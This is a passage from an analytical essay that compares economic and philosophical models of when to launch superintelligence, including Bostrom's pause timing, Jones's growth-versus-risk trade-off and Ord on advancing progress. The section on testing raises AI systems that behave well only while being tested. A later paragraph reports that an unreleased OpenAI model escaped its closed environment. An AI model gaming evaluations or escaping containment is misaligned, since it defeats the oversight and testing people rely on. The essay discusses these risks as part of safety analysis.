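A constant death rate of 0.76 per cent a year is wrong too, because it would mean the average person lives another 130 years. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they get older. If it starts at 0.76 per cent and doubles about every 19 years, they will live another 40 years on average. The wait is then about 15 years, and the risk at launch is about 10 per cent.

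The 6 per cent figure would suit a government that repeated the calculation each year for whoever was then alive, because births keep the world's population from ageing as fast as the people now in it. Bostrom's wider conclusion, that waiting for centuries rarely helps people now alive, holds under either correction. But either one lengthens the wait from less than ten years to ten or more, and cuts the acceptable risk by about half or more.

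### Binder's earlier rule

Bostrom cites a simpler timing model that Binder published in 2021. Binder wanted to maximize the chance that humanity survives, so his hazard rate covers only events that would kill everyone, such as a war fought with engineered diseases. Superintelligence might protect people from such events, which is the reason not to wait for ever. If λ is the yearly chance of extinction from these other causes, the risk at which to launch is

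*P* = λ / (*g* + λ).

With λ at 0.1 per cent and *g* at 10 per cent, this comes to about 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, the wait would be more than 35 years.

This is Bostrom's formula with *m*₁ set to zero and a different hazard rate in place of *m*₀. Bostrom's example gives 19 per cent and Binder's gives 1 per cent because Bostrom counts every ordinary death during the wait as a loss, while Binder counts only the chance that humanity dies out. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is about which of these losses matters.

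Binder also pointed out that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept more risk. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9 per cent. Suppose the risk is 12 per cent, and researchers then publish a technique that lowers it to 8. The government would launch at once, though it would be better for humanity if it waited until the risk fell to 1 per cent. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques can increase the danger. Without the technique, though, the same government would have launched about three years later, when the risk reached 9 per cent. Publishing the technique makes things worse only if someone would have used those three years to stop the government from launching, perhaps through a treaty.

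### Studying the finished system

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on it. Once developers have built one but not yet released it widely, researchers can test the actual system for failures and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

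He illustrates this with a four-stage schedule that begins when the system is ready. The last column is calculated from his rates and a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

If the system were ready today, Bostrom's best pause would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years at 80 per cent. The same lengths recur in his results because progress slows at those points. A pause worth making is therefore usually worth continuing to the end of a stage, which is the reasoning behind "slow to berth".

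"Swift to harbor" comes from letting the decision-maker choose the speed of development too. In one scenario, the system would normally take ten years to build, and the risk would fall by 5 per cent a year during that time. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, Bostrom finds it best to skip the ten years entirely, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. Developers would launch 8.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready, giving up a decade of slow safety progress to reach the fast progress sooner.

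From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the quick route lowers the risk to 26 per cent by launch, while taking the full ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years would lower it to about 16 per cent. With Bostrom's death rate of 1/40 a year, the quick route still gives the higher life expectancy, about 1,000 years against 900. With a death rate that starts at today's level and rises as people age, the slow route gives the higher figure, about 1,070 years against 1,025. Discounting at 3 per cent and assuming that life becomes twice as good would give the quick route a small lead again. In this example, the advice to hurry depends on an overstated death rate or on people's impatience for a better life. The case for pausing once the system exists is much stronger, because it assumes only that researchers learn fastest from the actual system.

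Death rates could also change while developers wait. They might double if weaker AI systems helped people make biological weapons or start wars. For a system that is ready today and has a starting risk of 20 per cent, Bostrom's best pause would then shorten from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 per cent would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate.

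Bostrom thinks it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years even before a treatment for ageing exists, if people became confident that doctors would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years. Most people now alive could expect to survive that long, and their risk of dying during the wait would be no higher than over ten years at present death rates. He doubts that weaker AI will lower death rates quickly, because new drugs need long trials. His doubt is reasonable for a pause of a year or two, but less so for the longer waits that follow from a realistic death rate.

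### Testing before launch

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, nobody knows how risky the AI system is. When the system is ready, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail it. After each result, the decision-maker revises the odds and decides whether to launch or keep working.

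The best plan is then a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible set of results. No date chosen in advance can do as well, because the developer would want to launch earlier after several passes and later after several failures. In the scenario where the system is ready today and progress slows to 5 per cent a year in the third stage, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1 per cent, 4.9 years if it was 50 per cent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent.

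Testing can either lengthen or shorten the wait. In that scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. But if progress in the third stage is 10 per cent a year, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. This is because a developer without tests would wait several years in case the system was dangerous, while testing lets a system that keeps passing launch sooner, and a few dangerous systems pass too. People gain on average in both cases, though never by more than 4 per cent. Bostrom attributes the small gains to the infrequent, weak tests he assumed, and says that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

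Real tests could also be worse than his. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If 95 per cent of safe systems pass a test and 50 per cent of dangerous ones do, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe from 50 to about 66 per cent. If dangerous systems have learned to behave well during tests, they might pass 95 per cent of the time too, and a pass would leave the chance at 50 per cent. A developer who didn't realize this would become more confident after every pass and launch too soon.

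Bostrom adds that testing is worthwhile only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A company that has announced a release date and borrowed against expected sales may be unwilling to do so.

### How a pause could do harm

These models treat the launch date as something that one person can set. In practice, Bostrom warns, people may try to bring about a good pause and get a bad one. He lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, including these:

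- A pause comes too early to help, and people then refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Developers move to countries with fewer rules, or governments exempt military projects, so that the work continues with less public oversight.
- Companies keep improving chips and methods during the pause. When it ends, they can build much stronger systems all at once, and nobody has had time to get used to weaker ones.
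- Countries accuse each other of cheating on an agreement, or cheat.
- Enforcing the pause requires so much surveillance that it leads towards tyranny.
- A temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.

The third danger can grow quickly. If better chips and methods double the effective computing power developers get for the same money every year, a five-year pause could end with systems trained on 32 times as much. A pause that also covered research on chips and methods would avoid this, but would be much harder to enforce.

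One of Bostrom's readers objected that many items on the list describe failed pauses rather than harm from a successful one. The objection is fair, but anyone campaigning for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail. A bigger problem is that Bostrom gives no probabilities. Some of the dangers also exist without a pause, since armies already want AI and governments already compete over it. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by persuading governments to spend more on safety research.

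A ban could become permanent without anyone planning it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Officials might likewise put off a launch each time the date arrived. If the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, waiting would suit them, however much it harmed the old and the sick. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant company or an international body with broad powers.

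### What makes AI safer, and who can wait

The rate of safety progress is the least well-supported number in these calculations. Nobody has measured it or knows how to tell whether the risk has fallen from 50 per cent to 45 per cent. Yet at a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best choice in the first model is to launch immediately if the rate is 1 per cent a year and to wait more than nine years if it is 10 per cent.

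The models also assume that risk falls with time. If progress depends on effort instead, governments and companies could speed it up by funding more safety research. Doubling the rate at which risk falls in the main example, from 10 to 20 per cent a year, would shorten the wait from 9.4 years to 7.3, cut the risk at launch from 19 to 10 per cent, and raise life expectancy from about 910 years to 1,060. Extra effort would therefore reduce both deaths during the wait and the risk of death from AI, whereas waiting longer reduces the second only by increasing the first. A pause in which companies laid off their safety researchers to save money would achieve very little.

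If progress depends mainly on access to capable systems, an early pause is also a poor choice, because it stops developers from building the systems that researchers need to study. This is Bostrom's best reason for pausing late. But his models put all the danger from the system itself at the moment of launch, so they assume that developers can keep a finished superintelligence in a laboratory without any risk. In 2026, a model that OpenAI had not released escaped its closed environment. For any one person, a 2.5 per cent yearly chance that a stored system would escape and kill everyone would be as bad as the doubled death rate in Bostrom's more dangerous scenario. This risk would shorten the best pause, but it would also be a reason not to hurry to build the system.

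Even a developer who knew the ideal wait might be unable to keep to it. Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who makes them. A leading company can delay to take extra precautions, which needs no new law and ends when a rival catches up. A government can impose a longer pause on every company in the country, but with more risk that the ban becomes permanent or that military work continues in secret. An international agreement could last longest and leave developers no other country to move to, but it would need the most intrusive enforcement. Bostrom is more hopeful about limited deals, in which the United States and China would both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

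With a lead of only a few months, a company could complete only the first stage of his schedule, which would cut a 50 per cent risk to 35 per cent. The second stage would cut it to 26 per cent but take another year, and by then a competitor would probably have a similar system. If the competitor launched that system with the risk still at 50 per cent, the first company's delay would not have protected anyone.

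## Economic growth weighed against the risk of extinction

Bostrom's calculations count years of life, but many people want AI sooner because it could make them richer. To compare money with lives, economists look at how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each want $1,000 more to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, employers pay $10 million for each expected death. American policymakers value a life at about that much.

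If the life of someone with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses this ratio to work out how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

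Jones imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year. American incomes have grown by about 2 per cent a year over the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, there is also a 1 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The planner should keep it running as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At first the left side is 0.01 × 6, or 6 per cent, so the AI is worth running.

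The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises as people get richer. Another dollar matters less to them, and they would lose a more comfortable life if they died, so they will give up a larger share of their consumption to avoid the same risk. The planner should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. (Bostrom's γ was about extra years of life, whereas this one is about consumption.) With γ at 1, which gives logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. With γ at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with γ at 3 a quarter as much. Jones's results differ enormously:

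| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 2 per cent a year the planner should never start, whatever γ is, because 0.02 × 6 is 12 per cent, more than the AI adds to consumption. At 1.5 per cent, by the same formula, a planner with logarithmic utility should run the AI for just under seven years and accept a total risk of about 10 per cent. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works, so nobody should read the table as advice about real AI.

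### Why the size of the prize may hardly matter

The effect of γ is clearer in a single hypothetical gamble, which is not one of Jones's results. Suppose an AI will either kill everyone at once or permanently multiply consumption by ten, and people who refuse the gamble keep what they have now. Death counts as 0 and present life as 6, since a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

With logarithmic utility, life after success is worth 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if the risk *p* satisfies

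(1 − *p*) × 8.3 > 6,

which means that *p* is below about 28 per cent. With γ at 2, life at *c* times present consumption is worth 7 − 1/*c*. Ten times the consumption raises that from 6 to 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13 per cent. Even unlimited consumption could not raise it above 7, so the acceptable risk never exceeds about 14 per cent.

| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
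|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 24% | 14% | 8% |
| No limit | 100% | 25% | 14% | 8% |

The promise of vast abundance therefore justifies a vast risk only if γ is 1 or less. At higher values, most of the benefit of higher income comes from the first few doublings, so a thousandfold gain justifies little more risk than a tenfold one.

Jones gets even lower figures for acceptable risk in a second model, where the planner faces a one-off risk and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. With γ at 2, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and up to 7.1 per cent for immediate infinite consumption. The 7.1 per cent figure is half the 14 per cent in the table above because people who refuse the gamble still get richer, only more slowly. With logarithmic utility, the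 planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

Economists estimate γ from the way people save, work and deal with financial risk, and many of their estimates fall between 1 and 2. The limit in the table is 100 per cent at one end of that range and 14 per cent at the other, so these estimates don't settle the matter. They also come from ordinary changes in income, and nobody has seen the effect of a sudden thousandfold rise. Such a rise might benefit people more than the formula implies if it brought entirely new goods. American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, for example, but even a rich person in 1870 could not have bought an antibiotic.

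### Longer lives raise the acceptable risk

Jones finds that keeping people alive longer changes his results far more than making them richer does. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, the acceptable one-off extinction risk rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent with γ at 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent with γ at 3. Extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does.

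Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 lowers the total discount rate from 2 per cent to 1.5. That makes the future worth a third more, so an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 per cent, becomes acceptable before counting any gain in consumption. Bostrom's thresholds were so high for the same reason, since he measured success in added years.

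If Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable extinction risk from an AI that brings infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent without medical gains, because extinction would destroy more value, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI also lowers the death rate. He chose a discount rate that, after accounting for births and deaths, comes to 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so AI makes the future about eleven times as valuable. He also holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

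Because such technical choices can move the result from 50 to 91 per cent, it is weak support for accepting any particular level of risk. The case for accepting more than a few per cent depends almost entirely on AI greatly lowering death rates, which no AI has yet done. It also assumes that a chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of the same share of humanity, which one of Bostrom's readers attacked. Jones points out that rejecting this assumption could lower his thresholds.

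He also leaves out waiting and safety research. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of his work, adds the option to pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the original code that had hidden some of the cases in which pausing was the best choice.

### What safety is worth

In a later paper on safety research, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with the covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 per cent of output a year. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even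 if future generations are given no weight.

The pandemic is a poor precedent for the larger figure. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk of death would have justified spending $30,000 a person, about ten times what Americans gave up. Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years to lose, but the gap still suggests that governments spend less on safety than the official value of a life implies they should.

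The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, and would be zero if it removed none. How much it would remove is as uncertain as the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's timing model. According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, Jones still recommends spending 5.9 per cent of output if the money removes only a fifth of the risk rather than half.

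*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats this uncertainty as the central problem. In its main scenario, an AI developer going at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan considers a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path, some months late. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it needs only an eighth of its capacity to repeat the path, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for more safety work.

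At the lowest research productivity for which this plan meets its targets for risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. By Jones's standards that is a very small loss for the added safety. But the 75 per cent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement, and the plan depends on what researchers learn from early systems still working on much stronger ones. If safety research is less productive than Gan's minimum, the developer has to accept either more danger or a longer delay.

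### When faster growth shortens the danger

In Jones's models, a planner who never switches on the AI faces no risk of extinction. Real societies already have nuclear weapons and are learning to engineer viruses, so they would remain at risk even if they never switched it on. If the risk of extinction were a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand.

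Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can make people safer in the long run, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 0.1 per cent a year until people develop good enough defences, which will take 100 years at the present pace. Their chance of surviving that period is about 90 per cent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the period would last only 50 years and the chance would rise to about 95 per cent. Aschenbrenner sums up the idea in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

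The argument depends on the danger eventually ending, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to because safety is a luxury. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income, but rich ones can give up some consumption for safety with little loss. Risk would then rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about pollution. In their main model, risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Extra consumption then loses value quickly as people get richer, which makes it a poor reason to gamble but also makes rich people willing to pay for safety.

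In an illustrative case, γ is 1.5 and the present hazard rate is 0.1 per cent, which starts to fall after about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then about 65 per cent. Jumping forward ten years raises it by only 0.7 percentage points, because the jump skips ten years of a small risk. If hurrying added a one-off risk of just over 1 per cent, it would cancel the gain. The margin is narrow for AI, where the fear is that companies in a hurry will skip tests.

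Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider risks that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. Doubling the speed of development halves the time it takes, so if it also doubles the yearly danger, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly danger, the total risk doubles. Good policy can make acceleration safer in more of these cases, though they warn that their formula exaggerates how easily one safety measure can cover several dangerous projects. In a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

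Defences also have to speed up when dangers do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective policies improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Faster AI development would fit that example better than their main model if legislatures and safety inspectors kept working at their present speed.

Their more optimistic results depend most on governments responding sensibly as people get richer. Some evidence suggests that they do. Medical research has taken a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But voters feel the benefits of safer cars and cleaner air themselves, while a country that prevents extinction mostly benefits foreigners. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100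 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a great deal, such as regulation and spending that serves several purposes. Even so, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that, by the cost-benefit standards they already use, governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes.

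Rivalry could keep risk high however rich people become. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, points out that a wealthy country may still build dangerous weapons because it fears conquest. Companies can be in the same position. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that rising wealth may come too late to help if an AI's values become fixed before people recognize the danger. These are plausible reasons why risk might not eventually fall as people get richer, and they apply more directly to AI than to most of the technologies behind past growth.

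### When a better technology should spread more slowly

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the odds. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask what society should do if it can learn over time whether a technology is dangerous. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, in which case some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back to the old one.

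Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose people start with a 20 per cent estimate that the technology is disastrous, and the harm from a disastrous technology has a 10 per cent chance of appearing each year. After ten years without a disaster they should lower their estimate to about 8 per cent, and after twenty to about 3 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that industries where the harm would be smallest should adopt the technology first, and that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as people become more confident.

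They also find that, after an initial period, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, so the damage grows along with the benefits. When the benefits will keep growing for a long time, missing the first few years makes little difference to the total. Their planner, unlike Jones's, is indifferent to risk, so its caution comes from the chance of getting stuck with something harmful.

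Two assumptions in the model make waiting look better than it may be. First, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Solar panels became cheap because people bought them, and AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers, so slow adoption could slow the improvement too. Second, people learn about the danger without using the technology. If some problems appear only in use, people would learn more from a small early release than from a ban.

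We also learn little by waiting if the danger stays hidden for a long time. If the danger had a 1 per cent chance of becoming apparent each year instead of 10, ten years without any sign of it would lower the 20 per cent estimate only to about 18. An AI that would turn dangerous only when it became much more capable could look safe for just as long.

The assumption that adoption may be irreversible is better supported. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that could not stop pupils using chatbots even after it became clear that the pupils were learning less. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back. The case for slow adoption is weaker when a company runs a model on its own computers, because the company can switch it off.

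Firms will adopt AI too quickly if other people bear part of the harm. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads lies and damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman think taxes set separately for each industry could correct this. If governments can't manage that, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them beforehand. That approach is reasonable for harms a company can survive and pay for, but not for extinction, because no court would be left to collect damages.

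### When science creates its own dangers

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, also estimates what research is worth if some of it helps people build weapons. He first calculates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good, through higher incomes and better health, as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then supposes that biologists will soon make it much easier for terrorists to design deadly viruses, and that faster science would make this happen sooner.

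Leaving extinction aside, he finds that science remains worth speeding up as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 per cent a year to the death rate. With 8.2 billion people, that is about 12 million extra deaths a year. The World Health Organization put the toll of covid at about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 together, so new diseases would have to be deadlier than covid every year to cancel the benefits.

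Clancy compares this limit with forecasts from a tournament of 170 people. About half were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting events over short periods. Both groups expected engineered viruses to become more dangerous. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that one would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 per cent. Clancy finds that even the experts' forecasts imply far fewer deaths than his limit, so ordinary disasters, however terrible, do not make faster science a mistake.

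The risk of extinction could change whether science is worth speeding up. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts of the yearly risk are 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, speeding up science is not worth it for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. Scaling that threshold in proportion to the superforecasters' lower risk gives roughly 14,000 years. The choice of which group to trust therefore matters more than any estimate Clancy could make of the benefits of science.

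Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record of accuracy comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. The experts know more biology, though people who worry about engineered viruses may be more likely to study them. Both groups made their forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

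AI might also produce defences against those weapons, which strengthens the case for differential technological development. John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could keep useful and harmful research apart for more than about five years. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if powerful AI is close.

His estimates do not cover the danger from AI itself. He left it out partly because companies set the pace of AI research, and he was studying universities and public institutes. Someone could accept his case for spending more on science and still think AI companies should slow down.

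## Future generations and losses that cannot be undone

Clancy's answer depended on whether humanity's future is worth more than a hundred years of present-day welfare. If possible future people count, that future could be worth vastly more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate how much value humanity loses by being slow to settle space.

He began with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10^13 stars. An advanced civilization might run computers around each star at 10^42 operations per second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If computers can run human minds, the supercluster could support

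10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, every second of delay costs roughly 10^29 lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could be a person, Bostrom has a more cautious figure of ten billion biological people around each star. That still means losing more than ten trillion lives a second.

This looks like an overwhelming argument for hurrying, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Delay only makes the future start later, whereas extinction destroys all of it. Suppose a settled supercluster would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is then worth 1 per cent of the whole, which is as much as humanity would lose through a delay of

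0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. When we counted only deaths among people now alive, a year's delay had to lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points, over seven million times as much. The encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* points out that many writers now use Bostrom's title for the loss from extinction, but he meant the much smaller loss from delay.

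The result depends on giving future welfare the same weight as present welfare. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a year's delay would reduce the future's value by about 1 per cent instead of a billionth, which would remove most of the case for patience. Economists have good reason to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer and need it less, but it is harder to justify caring less about someone's pain just because she will be born later.

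### Why counting only the living favours speed

Bostrom also asked what follows from a person-affecting view. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and which children they have, so our choices will make hardly anyone in the distant future better or worse off, because different people will exist instead. On this view, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills.

If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom thought this would make extinction terrible, on a par with world poverty and disease, but not more important than everything else. However, he also thought it overconfident to say there is less than a 1 per cent chance that some people alive today will live that long. Those who did might enjoy billions of years of life with greatly expanded minds, so even a 1 per cent chance could be enormously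 valuable to people alive now.

People alive today can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. For someone who counts only the living, speed is therefore as important as safety, and they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Someone who counts all possible people should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out that balance in detail. Häggström finds the paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic, but Bostrom had described the same reasoning 23 years earlier. Bostrom says he might never do the matching analysis for the impersonal view. Binder's rule, which recommended launching at a risk of about 1 per cent instead of 19, is a rough guide to what he might find if he did.

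### Bringing everything forward by a century

Many people support faster progress for a simpler reason. Life has been getting better, so if everything happened a year sooner, nearly every later year would be better. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that humanity will end one day, and that the argument works only if faster progress does not bring that day forward too.

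Suppose humanity has four centuries left, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, and a burst of progress puts everything a century ahead.

| | First century | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Burst, humanity ends on the same date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| Burst, humanity ends a century sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 90 |

If an asteroid is going to hit on a fixed date, moving progress ahead by a century means that people skip a century worth 10 and gain one worth 50. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some future invention, moving progress ahead brings that invention a century sooner, so people skip the century worth 10 and gain nothing in return.

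Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives general formulas. If *v*₀ is the value of a year now, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the end, and everything moves forward by *t* years, the total changes by about

(*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *t* if the end stays where it is,

−*v*₀ × *t* if the end moves too.

Nobody knows whether faster progress would bring humanity's end forward. The sun will burn out on the same date whatever people do, but a war fought with new weapons would come sooner if people invented the weapons sooner. Humanity has survived natural dangers for about 300,000 years, which suggests that the natural risk is small, so an early end would more likely come from something people had made. Faster progress could still be a good bet if the future is going to be much better than the present. Suppose a year at the end is worth ten times a year now. Advancing progress by one year would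 then gain the value of nine present years if the end date is fixed, and lose the value of one if the end comes a year sooner. A 10 per cent chance that the date is fixed is enough to break even, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1.

All this assumes that life today is good overall. A reader of Ord's essay thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives, and that progress will eventually end factory farming. If the reader is right, *v*₀ is negative, and skipping a year is a benefit even if humanity ends a year sooner. Ord accepts the logic but notes that supporters of progress don't usually argue this way.

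Even when humanity's end date is fixed, the gain from advancing progress by a year is limited. A longer future increases that gain only to the extent that it reaches greater heights, whereas every extra year adds to the value of avoiding extinction. For a species that would otherwise last a million years, Ord estimates that advancing everything by a year is about as good as raising its chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that much would be much easier, since advancing all progress by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

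On Ord's analysis, inevitability is a weak reason to hurry. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only made it arrive sooner. If full automation is inevitable, Mechanize can likewise only make it arrive sooner. Preventing extinction is different, because after an extinction nobody would be left to put it right.

### The danger of standing still

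When someone asked supporters of progress to answer Ord, the reply in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* recommended reading Aschenbrenner, who argues that stagnation is also dangerous. Bostrom makes the same argument about AI, because he expects the risk of extinction from causes other than AI to grow as other powerful technologies arrive, and a superintelligence might reduce that risk.

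The risk of extinction from other dangers is a better reason for speed than the waste Bostrom described in 2003, even for someone who cares mainly about future generations. If those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, a year's delay reduces the future's expected value by a thousandth, instead of the billionth lost through waste.

Imagine that launching superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk, and that a successful launch would end all other risks. Waiting 20 years would expose humanity to about a 2 per cent chance of extinction from something else. The wait is worthwhile if it brings the risk from AI below 8.2 per cent, since

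0.98 × (1 − 0.082) ≈ 0.90.

This is a modest requirement for 20 years of safety research. But if other dangers posed a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, no amount of research could justify waiting 20 years, because humanity would have only an 82 per cent chance of surviving that long.

Ord allows that faster progress could help if it let humanity avoid some of the danger. He doubts that natural threats are large enough to justify speeding up much, and man-made threats mostly come from progress itself. Speeding up everything would therefore bring forward engineered diseases along with the defences against them. Speeding up only the defences avoids this problem, but that is an argument for differential technological development rather than for faster progress in general.

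Another of Ord's readers describes a broader argument, that societies start to decline when they stop advancing. Decline might leave people less able to survive a war or a volcanic eruption. This is plausible, but it shows at most that some progress is better than none. A country could keep growing at its present rate without building superintelligence this decade.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

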